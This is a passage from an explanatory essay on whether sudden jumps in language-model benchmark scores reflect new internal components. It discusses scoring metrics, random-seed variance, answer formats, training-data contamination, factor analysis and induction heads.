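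The researchers then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Only 4 of its 39 preferred metrics had produced any of the emergent abilities on an earlier hand-compiled list. Exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise accounted for over 92% of the list. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks use these two metrics. A more direct test used Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. On tasks where the models' multiple-choice score had jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities a model gives the options are from the correct answer.

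Chance could also produce some of the steep curves on such a list. BIG-Bench's tasks, scores and model families can be combined in roughly 88,000 ways (220 × 40 × 10), and Schaeffer and colleagues warn that among so many, a few may show a jump by luck.

Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose in networks that process images. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score jumped. A transformer that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they gave it credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly. These experiments show that scoring alone can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The paper explicitly leaves open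 whether language models can have emergent abilities, and claims only that the ones reported so far may be products of the analysis.

### Abilities that matter only when complete

Some critics accept the calculation but think the jumps still matter. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete jumps steadily higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle because one wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can ruin the result. Jason Wei, who compiled the list of emergent abilities, similarly argues in Quanta Magazine that only the right answer matters in arithmetic.

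This is a good reason to keep measuring exact match, since a calculator user has no use for a sum with four correct digits out of five. But it doesn't support the inference that a jump in exact match reflects a new component, because gradual improvement in what the network already does can also bring it to a fully correct answer for the first time.

### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some abilities stay at chance level and then improve even when the score is continuous. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, tested checkpoints on 12 sets of questions, and plotted each score against the loss on the training text instead of model size. On 8 of the 12 sets, performance improved from the beginning.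 On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, all three models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

For the exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and with the Brier score. The turning point at 2.2 remained in both cases. The Brier score had also improved before that point, but this can happen without a model getting better at answering the questions, if it becomes less sure of its guesses. The score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. A model that always gives four options 25% each scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. A model that always gives 70% to option A and 10% to each of the others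 averages 1.02 if every option is correct equally often. Both get a quarter of the questions right, so a model that moves from the second pattern to the first improves its score without becoming more accurate. Falling confidence could also partly explain LaMDA's smooth Brier curves.

Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually after the loss fell below 2.2, which makes the change a turning point rather than a leap. They note that this value depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens, so it can't serve as a threshold for other models. They did not use continuous scores for the mathematical word problems, but all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the turning point on the exam questions.

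### Smooth is not the same as predictable

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that continuous scores make progress predictable as well as smooth. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that progress on multiple-choice tests is often hard to predict even with continuous scores. They tested five families of language models on 12 benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely a model's score followed the computation used to train it.

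The researchers started with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this quantity had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation. When the researchers considered only the listed answers and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, the share of questions with such a strong correlation fell to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score changed little, and converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

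Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends partly on how it spreads probability over the wrong options. A model that gives the correct one of four options a probability of 40% answers correctly if it gives the others 20% each, but wrongly if it gives a single one of them 60%. As models grow, the correct option and the most probable wrong one can both gain probability smoothly. The answer changes at the size where one overtakes the other, so it can go from wrong to right without any sudden change in the model. Shifts in probability among the wrong options don't cancel out over many questions, so averaging doesn't restore the link between scores and computation. Even a continuous score can be nearly as hard to predict as accuracy if it depends on the wrong options.

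Predictable improvement may not be the norm. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 tasks. On 18 of them (39%), performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Sudden rises were only one of the patterns among the other 28 tasks (61%). On some, performance got worse as the loss fell, and on others it rose and fell, was too noisy to follow a line, or had no trend. A researcher who tests a handful of models on an irregular task can therefore easily mistake a fluctuation for a breakthrough.

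Lourie and colleagues also compared two projects that had tested similar models on the same tasks. On Commonsense QA, scores rose and fell in one project but improved steadily in the other. The projects differed in model design, prompts and the number of answer options. A jump that depends on such details is weak evidence about the ability itself. The comparison covers only these two projects, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods could make scores more predictable.

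Later work suggests they were right. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a power law in training computation when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of curves fits every task, and uses a neural network to extrapolate instead. The network's predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

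*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) studies tasks on which small models score zero. The researchers gave models varying amounts of help, which turned each benchmark into a series of easier ones, and fitted a single formula relating accuracy to model size and amount of help. The formula predicted the accuracy of larger models without help, even when the smaller models had scored zero without it. Small models that all scored zero had differed in how close they were to solving the problems.

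### What a smooth score leaves open

A discrete component can form even if a continuous score rises smoothly. For example, a ten-token answer might depend on five components, each of which makes two tokens correct, and each larger model in a series might have one more component than the last. The number of correct tokens then rises in even steps from 0 to 10, but exact match stays at zero until a model has all five components, then jumps to 100%. A line through the token counts looks like steady progress and hides the separate components, while the jump in exact match makes the fifth component look like the whole ability.

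The average can also hide sudden changes that happen on different problems at different times, as in the quantization model. If a jump disappears under partial credit, there is therefore one less reason to believe that a component formed, but one may still have formed. Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the losses on individual examples and inside networks during training. They leave open which jumps in behaviour come from a real change in the network's internal mechanisms.

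### Two hundred networks learning to add

Every curve of performance against model size also partly reflects chance, because each point usually comes from a single training run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by training small transformers to add, using 200 random seeds for each model size.

The networks trained on sums of numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote each answer backwards, starting with the units, so they could compute each carry before the digit that depended on it. They also received markers showing which digits had the same place value. In earlier work, transformers with these two aids could add numbers 10 to 15 digits longer than any they had trained on. A high test score is therefore good evidence that a network learned a general method rather than memorized a table.

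One series of experiments varied the number of attention heads per layer from 1 to 12 in networks with six layers. The other varied the number of layers from 1 to 12, with eight heads in each layer. The smallest networks all failed the test. At many larger sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of runs scoring high and another low, although runs of the same size differed only in their seeds.

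Exact match could have created these clusters. A network that gets 90% of digits right would solve only about 1.5% of sums with 40-digit answers, so networks with quite different abilities could pile up near zero. The researchers therefore used a continuous score as well. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, and averaged these values over all the sums:

error = average over sums of maxᵢ(lossᵢ).

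This error score is a natural counterpart to exact match, because a single bad token spoils the answer under both. If even the worst token has a loss below 0.69, the network gives every correct token a probability above 50% and so ranks it above every other token. Unlike exact match, the error score changes continuously with those probabilities. The runs still formed two clusters, so the division between success and failure was not just an effect of a cutoff.

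These clusters are better evidence for discreteness than a steep curve is, because networks of the same size, trained on sums drawn in the same way, mostly either learned a method that extended to longer numbers or didn't. The clusters don't show what the successful networks had that the others lacked. All the networks trained until they stopped improving on sums of up to 35 digits, so the ones that failed on longer numbers could probably carry, but may have lacked a way to match up digits in positions they had never seen. The experiment also compares finished networks, so it doesn't establish whether the successful ones acquired their method suddenly.

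### Minimum capacity

Highly successful runs first appeared with three layers in one series and with two heads per layer in the other. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. They identified them by comparing the distribution of results at each size with the distribution at the largest size. The difference shrank abruptly when the first successful runs appeared, then changed slowly. Success became the most common result only in larger networks.

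Minimum capacity is not a fixed number of parameters. If the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, as in a standard transformer, two layers with eight heads each contain about five times as many weights as six layers with two heads each. But some runs succeeded in the smaller network, and none did in the larger one. The number of layers evidently matters separately from the number of parameters, perhaps because the method needs several steps in sequence.

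### One run per size

If some training runs succeed and others fail, a gradual change in the chance of success can look like a sudden change in ability. The following invented example uses networks of six sizes. A run scores 90% if it learns the task and 2% if it doesn't.

| Size | Chance that a run learns the task | Average score over many runs | One series of single runs | Another series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
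| 1 | 5% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 2% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 37% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 60% | 55% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 95% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

Although the average rises steadily, a researcher who trains one network of each size has a 55% chance of seeing a single clean jump, as in the first series. The jump falls between sizes 3 and 4 in only 21% of all series, so someone who repeats the experiment may well find a different "threshold". Using the same seed number for every size doesn't help, because networks of different sizes still get unrelated starting weights.

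The addition experiment followed this pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain network size, while the average score and the share of runs that solved more than 20% of the sums both rose gradually. However, the share of successful runs changed abruptly between two layers and three, because the networks reached the minimum capacity needed for the task. The average score improved as the networks grew because more runs succeeded and because the successful runs became more accurate.

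Zhao and colleagues also looked for the steepest and straightest curves that single seeds could produce. They divided the total rise in a curve by the typical step between neighbouring points, and calculated the typical step in two ways. For the scores 2, 3, 4, 88 and 90, the total rise is 88 and the steps are 1, 1, 84 and 2. The root of the mean squared step is 42, which gives a "linearity" of 2.1. The root of the median squared step is only 1.6, which gives a "breakthroughness" of 56. For the evenly spaced scores 2, 24, 46, 68 and 90, both measures equal 4. In a second task, counting from one number to another, one seed gave a clear breakthrough and another an almost straight line, with the same training data and settings. The researchers selected these two seeds because they were extreme, so the comparison shows that both kinds of curve are possible but not how common they are.

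Chance can also produce a decline. In the counting task, the average score fell and then rose as the networks became wider. The successful runs improved throughout, but the average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

### When failure is another rule

Networks in the low cluster may still have learned something. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, which in English means moving the main auxiliary verb to the front. "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?" The training questions also fitted a simpler, incorrect rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. That rule would start this question with "Can". Other training sentences, which the networks only had to copy, contained indirect evidence about grammar.

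The researchers tested the networks on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. With one mixture of training sentences, the scores of three-layer networks clustered around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger networks were more consistent, but the seed affected which rule they followed. A jump from 0% to 100% between two of these runs would mean that one rule had replaced another. Describing it as the gain of a missing component would overlook the rule already learned by the network that scored 0%.

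### How far chance explains jumps in language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks because researchers can't afford to train hundreds of large language models from scratch. But Zhao and colleagues found clusters on a multiple-choice test after partly resetting and retraining larger language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that small Pythia models learned to continue a repeated sequence with only some seeds, and at varying points in training. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes tested succeeded.

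Some abilities vary less between runs. Barez and colleagues cite work in which language models generally acquired abilities at similar stages of training whatever the seed, although a few runs were very different. The steep drop in BERT's loss also came at about the same time with all three seeds Chen and colleagues used. But three runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. If 20% of runs failed, all three would succeed 51% of the time.

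These results support the idea that networks either learn certain skills or don't, but they undermine the idea that a jump marks the smallest size at which a network can learn them. If only 5% of runs at some size learn a skill, a researcher who trains one network of that size will usually conclude that it is too small. The researcher would need about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one succeed.

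## Jumps explained by answer format, training data or one general ability

A jump can appear with every random seed and under every scoring rule and still have little to do with the subject of the test. A model needs some chemistry to do well on a chemistry exam, but it also has to answer in the required format, and it may have just learned that format. Alternatively, its developers may have added training text that resembles the exam, or its general ability may have risen steadily over a long period until it reached the exam's level of difficulty. The score really does improve in all these cases, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the model has just acquired a chemistry concept.

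### Answering with a letter

Many popular tests are multiple-choice, including MMLU, one of the most widely used, which covers a wide range of academic subjects and gives four options per question. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, distinguishes two ways of putting such a question to a model. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt includes all the options, labelled A to D, and the model has to produce the right letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to the text of each option. The most probable option counts as the model's choice. The cloze format can't handle an option such as "none of the above", and the result depends on how researchers adjust the probabilities, for instance to account for options of different lengths.

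A model may be able to identify the right answer but fail to give its letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla beat chance on MMLU when the researchers scored the text of the answers, but not when they scored the letters. They also tested versions with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters on questions that needed no knowledge, in which the model had to pick the option containing a random token named in the question. Only the largest version beat chance. So if MMLU letter scores rise steeply between 7 and 70 billion parameters, part of the rise comes from learning to match an option to its label.

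Scores on the two formats also improve at different times during training. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) cites a report on SmolLM2, a small open model, whose letter scores on MMLU rose above 25% only after 6 trillion tokens of training. Its cloze scores had levelled off well before then.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) measured the letter-matching skill by itself, using questions that contain their own answers. A typical prompt contains the statement that corn is yellow, a question about corn's colour, and a list of four colours. Every model they compared could write "yellow" when there were no options, so any errors had to come from the multiple-choice format. The accuracy of Olmo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rose from close to chance after 80,000 training steps to close to 100% after 100,000, when it still did poorly on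 harder multiple-choice tests.

Wiegreffe and colleagues used patching to find out how a finished, instruction-tuned version of Olmo chooses a letter. They ran the model on a question whose right answer was B, then on the same question with the options rearranged so that the right answer was A, and copied activity from the first run into the second. Copying the output of layer 24 (of 32) was enough to switch the answer to B, and a single attention head in that layer caused most of this effect. In later layers, a few heads raised the probability of the chosen letter, while the MLPs raised all four letters about equally. The same layers mattered for the colour questions and for HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

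The model could also use unfamiliar labels. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, it first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, then switched to the labels in the prompt at layer 29. This fits a proposal discussed in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) that a model first finds the position of the right option in the list and then looks up the symbol there.

Letter matching is therefore a good candidate for a reusable component, since it does one narrow job for tests on very different subjects. If it caused a jump, the argument from sudden gains would be partly right, because the jump would mark the arrival of a component. But that component would have nothing to do with history or chemistry, and scores on many benchmarks could rise together without the model learning any new facts about their subjects. Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the heads only in finished models,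 however, so they did not show that those heads formed between steps 80,000 and 100,000.

### From 0% to chance

Zhao and colleagues produced a jump on MMLU that requires almost no knowledge. They took the half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 and randomly reinitialized its last attention layer and its output layer, which turns the network's activity into token probabilities. They then trained the whole model further on different mixtures of news articles and MMLU training questions, using 80 sets of random starting values for each mixture.

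When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near 0%. With 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. Since random guessing gives 25%, a model can go from 0% to 25% just by learning to reply with one of the four letters. Only accuracy above 25% is evidence that it recovered some knowledge of the subjects.

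A model that hasn't learned the format scores 0% here because it writes something other than a letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the four letters, so the same model would score about 25% in their tests. The level of the plateau before a jump therefore depends on the scoring method, even when the jump has the same cause.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, and a statistical test showed that the split was unlikely to be due to chance. With 5% MMLU data, clusters appeared in the loss but not in accuracy, because nearly all the runs had an accuracy close to zero. The loss on the training mixture formed a single cluster. A larger Qwen2.5 model (1.5 billion parameters) scored around the level of random guessing or better in all 80 runs with the 10% mixture.

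The original Qwen models could already answer multiple-choice questions, so the experiment tested how they relearned a skill after losing part of the mechanism for it. A model learning the format for the first time might learn it differently. But the experiment shows that a large and repeatable change in an MMLU score can come from the format alone.

### When the format is not enough

If a model stored its knowledge in one place and the answer format only gave access to it, learning a format should make all the facts the model already knows available at once. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this prediction in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* with 230 facts, such as the capitals of countries and the instruments that musicians play. They asked about each fact in six formats at 105 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters.

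Let *E(f, t)* be the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gives fact *f* in format *t*. Let *E(f, other)* be the first at which it gives that fact in any other format, and *E(t)* the first at which it reliably gives at least a quarter of all the facts in format *t*. If all formats draw on the same stored fact, then

*E(f, t)* ≤ max(*E(f, other)*, *E(t)*).

For example, suppose the model can complete "The capital of France is" from step 50,000 and becomes competent at multiple-choice questions at step 90,000. It should then be able to pick Paris from a list by step 90,000. This prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test it. For a version with 32 billion parameters, it failed in 50.3%.

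Getting a quarter of the facts right is a lenient standard for competence, and some failures may have occurred because the model had only partly learned the format. Even so, the results suggest that a model can give some facts in a new format immediately and others only much later or never. Its score could then jump when it learns the format and keep rising as it becomes able to give more facts in that format.

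### Putting models on an equal footing

Developers can teach a format deliberately. Since late 2023, many have included question-and-answer material in their main training data or chosen that data by its effect on benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls such practices training on the test task. It distinguishes them from cheating, in which the training data includes the test questions themselves.

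They compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. To separate the effect of newer training practices from the effect of scale, they fitted the formula

*A* = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r*.

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used in training and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy stays flat until log *C* reaches *c*ₑ, then rises linearly with log *C*, with slope α. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

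Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave all the models the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematical examples. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests. The researchers also recreated the advantage by giving extra training to only some of the older models.

Changing the format had much the same effect. The table shows the size of the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

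| Test | Cloze format | Multiple-choice format | Multiple-choice after the same extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally use the cloze format, and the newer models had no real advantage on them until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple-choice. Memorization of test questions would not explain this pattern well, because a model that had memorized the answers should also do well in the cloze format.

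Extra training on 64,000 examples also made the jump occur with less computation. Before it, the older models' MMLU scores rose above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training. After it, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times fewer. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation in scores before the extra training and 95% after it. The Pythia models had all scored at chance on MMLU, so larger versions looked no better than small ones. After the extra training, their scores rose with scale much like those of two other model families.

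The original jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, but progress was smoother in the cloze format, so the jump did not mark the size at which models acquire the relevant knowledge. The turning point that Du and colleagues found on exam questions may have a similar cause, because partial credit doesn't help a model that can't match letters to answers.

The case is weaker for GSM8K. Several hundred thousand mathematical examples can teach a model some mathematics, so older models could have caught up even if they could not solve the problems before. The cloze results provide a check without extra training for MMLU, but there was no such check for GSM8K's word problems.

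### Test questions in disguise

Training data can also raise a score by containing reworded test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for these in a 1% sample of the text in Olmo 3's main training stage and in all the data from its later stages. They counted a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Developers usually filter their data by looking for matching strings of text, but no single method the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

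The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on those questions and on the other half, for which the model had seen no reworded versions. When reworded questions made up only 4 in every 10,000 training examples, which the researchers estimate is the natural rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. The benchmark related to MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance before and after training, so a small gain might not have shown up.

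A model may answer unseen questions correctly without having learned a general method. If a new model's score jumps because its training data contain more of these duplicates, the model may have learned something general enough to solve new MuSR questions but too narrow to count as a reusable component. Spiesberger and colleagues compared scores before and after extra training and did not trace curves, so their results show how large such a gain can be but not how often it causes a jump.

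### One ability, two jumps

Even with the same format and comparable training data, separate jumps need not mean separate acquisitions. Item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who have answered different questions, assigns each person an ability *q* and each question a difficulty *b*. A simple version gives the chance of a correct answer as

1 / (1 + exp(−4(*q* − *b*))).

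The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The number 4 sets how steeply it rises around that point. In the following invented example, a model's ability grows by the same amount from each row to the next, and all the questions within a benchmark are equally hard:

| Ability *q* | Score on a benchmark with *b* = 2 | Score on a benchmark with *b* = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 2% | below 1% |
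| 1.5 | 12% | below 1% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 3.0 | 98% | 50% |
| 3.5 | above 99% | 88% |
| 4.0 | above 99% | 98% |

The first score jumps from 12% to 88% as ability goes from 1.5 to 2.5, and the second makes the same jump as ability goes from 2.5 to 3.5. Both jumps come from a steady increase in ability, the only quantity that changed. If the first benchmark tested arithmetic and the second tested logic, a researcher might mistakenly conclude that the model had acquired a component for arithmetic and then one for logic.

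If this explanation is right, jumps should be steepest on benchmarks whose questions are about equally hard. If half the questions had a difficulty of 2 and half a difficulty of 3, ability would have to rise by two units for the score to climb from 6% to 94%. The same benchmarks should also be harder for every model, and two models with the same score on one benchmark should have the same score on any other. A model that scored higher than another on arithmetic but lower on logic would contradict the theory, unless the difference was due to chance.

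*What do Language Models Learn and When?* reports that different model families tend to acquire skills in a similar order. Either one general ability that improves or separate components that models learn in a fixed sequence would produce such an order.

### How many abilities do benchmarks measure?

Researchers have used factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for human intelligence tests, to try to count the abilities behind benchmark scores. It looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. A test's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72.

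Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 82% of the variation. They concluded that the models' capabilities are "not monolithic", which is evidence against a single general ability.

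The evidence for exactly three factors is thin. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that 29 language models is a small sample and that the three-factor model fitted the data somewhat poorly, although a second method better suited to small samples also produced three factors. Two versions of the same large InstructGPT model scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, while the other 27 models all scored between −0.6 and 1.04, so the factor may largely reflect what set those two apart. The factor labels are also uncertain, because tests of social bias and common misconceptions loaded more heavily on "reasoning" than mathematical word problems did.

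Later analyses found different numbers of factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which found an average correlation of 0.73 and an acceptable fit with two factors.

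These studies used different models, tests and rules for deciding when to stop adding factors. Ten benchmarks all designed to measure general intelligence will probably yield fewer factors than 44 tasks that include summarization, dialogue and legal questions. Maimon and colleagues' eight factors changed little when they removed 30% of the models at random, so the result doesn't depend on a few models. But they present eight as a compromise between statistical support and ease of interpretation, and do not claim it is the true number of skills.

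The same correlations can also support two different descriptions. Suppose mathematics tests have loadings of 0.9 on a mathematical factor and 0.3 on a verbal one, and reading tests have the reverse. The correlation between a mathematics test and a reading test is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.54. The two factors can be replaced with a general ability, on which every test has a loading of 0.85, and a second factor, on which mathematics tests have a loading of 0.42 and reading tests −0.42. The correlation is then 0.85² − 0.42², which is again about 0.54, and all the other correlations stay the same too. The data therefore can't show whether the models have two special abilities or one general ability and a tendency to favour one subject.

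Indices that combine many benchmarks into one score per model rely on the strong correlations between tests. Such a score can be a good summary and still hide differences. Maimon and colleagues compare two models with almost the same rating (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Their profiles across the eight factors differed clearly.

### Differences between models and parts of one model

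Factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, but it reveals little about how any one of them works. In the quantization model, for instance, all networks learn quanta in the same order, and larger networks learn more of them. The number of quanta a network has learned therefore determines its score on every test. A factor analysis of such networks would probably find one dominant factor, even though each network consists entirely of discrete units.

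Correlations between tests can also fail to reveal a component that all the models share. If 60 models are equally good at copying from context, copying doesn't cause differences in their scores, so it adds nothing to the correlations, even if every test depends on it.

Likewise, finding several factors does not show that a model has several components. Burnell and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling. Such tuning could produce separate factors for reasoning and language modelling even if both kinds of task used many of the same attention heads, because it might change how the model uses those heads.

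Researchers have to intervene in a model to learn whether two tasks share a component in it. Elhelo and colleagues searched four fully trained models for small sets of attention heads and neurons that were needed for one fact in one format. In one model, ablating such a set cut accuracy on the chosen fact and format by 29 to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%. A model could therefore score well on two tests of the same fact while relying partly on different components. However, the search was designed to favour sets with such narrow effects, so it can't rule out that the formats also share some components.

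## Sudden gains traced to a component inside the network

The argument's third premise is that a jump marks the arrival of one discrete component. No score can establish this, however well designed the test, so researchers have looked inside networks at checkpoints before and after a jump. The weakest evidence they offer is that a component forms in the same stretch of training as the jump, which could also happen if both had a common cause. A correlation across training runs, in which runs with more of the component score higher, has the same weakness. An intervention provides stronger evidence because the researcher blocks, hastens or inserts the component and then checks whether the score changes accordingly.

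### Induction heads

The best-known case is the pair of attention heads that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a network is given "red fox sat red" and has to predict the next word. In one layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the position of "fox" also stores the information that "red" came just before. In a later layer, an *induction head* compares the current token, "red", with this stored information at every earlier position. It attends to the match at "fox" and raises the probability that "fox" comes next. The same steps work for any tokens, including random ones. They need at least two layers, because the induction head uses the output of the previous-token head.

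Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked these heads through the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by giving each model a repeated sequence of random tokens and measuring how much of each head's attention went to the token that should come next. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

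In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 was below 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4, where it stayed. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, a difference of 0.15 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability 16% higher at position 500 than at position 50, and a difference of 0.4 means 49% higher. Induction heads formed during the same period, when the overall loss curve also had a small bump. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

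The models' predictions also changed as they would if the models had begun copying from earlier text. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became better at completing the name "Dursleys" after it had appeared once. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in language would be unlikely to cause that mistake.

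All of this is evidence from timing. To intervene, Olsson and colleagues changed the design of the network. A head chooses where to attend by comparing a list of numbers from the current position, the query, with a list from each earlier position, the key. In the altered "smeared key" design, the key at position *j* became a mixture of its usual value and the one before it:

new *k*ⱼ = *s* × *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) × *k*ⱼ₋₁,

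where *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key for "fox" can then contain "red" from the start, so one head can do the work of two. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning that they otherwise never had, and two-layer models showed it earlier. The jump therefore moved when the researchers made the component easier to build, although the same change could also help any other mechanism that compares a token with its neighbour.

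Ablation supports the link between induction heads and in-context learning in small models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models that also had MLPs, removing the induction heads clearly reduced it. Olsson and colleagues consider this second result only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism, because attention heads and MLPs can produce in-context learning together.

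The evidence is weaker for the larger models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for them and only about 15 checkpoints each, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. In most of these models, most of the jump fell between one checkpoint at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion. Anything else that formed in that interval would seem to coincide with the jump. The researchers themselves suggest that the jump may instead mark when a network learns to chain heads across layers in general, and a large network has room for many chains besides induction.

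*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested trained models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on artificial sequences. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance, while the largest got much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. The models therefore relied on their induction heads for this task, but ablation after training can't show whether those heads formed suddenly.

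Other studies question whether induction heads appear all at once. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) calls the match in timing an "interesting coincidence" and notes how little researchers knew about how these heads emerge. Barez and colleagues report that in controlled settings many heads gradually develop induction-like behaviour, and that the sharp change in performance comes from the total of their largely additive contributions. They also cite evidence that some induction heads later turn into function-vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of the task illustrated by a prompt's examples and come to dominate learning from such examples. Induction heads are therefore good evidence that a change in a network's internal mechanism can cause a jump in performance, but weaker evidence that the change is the sudden appearance of one lasting component.

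### Grammar in BERT

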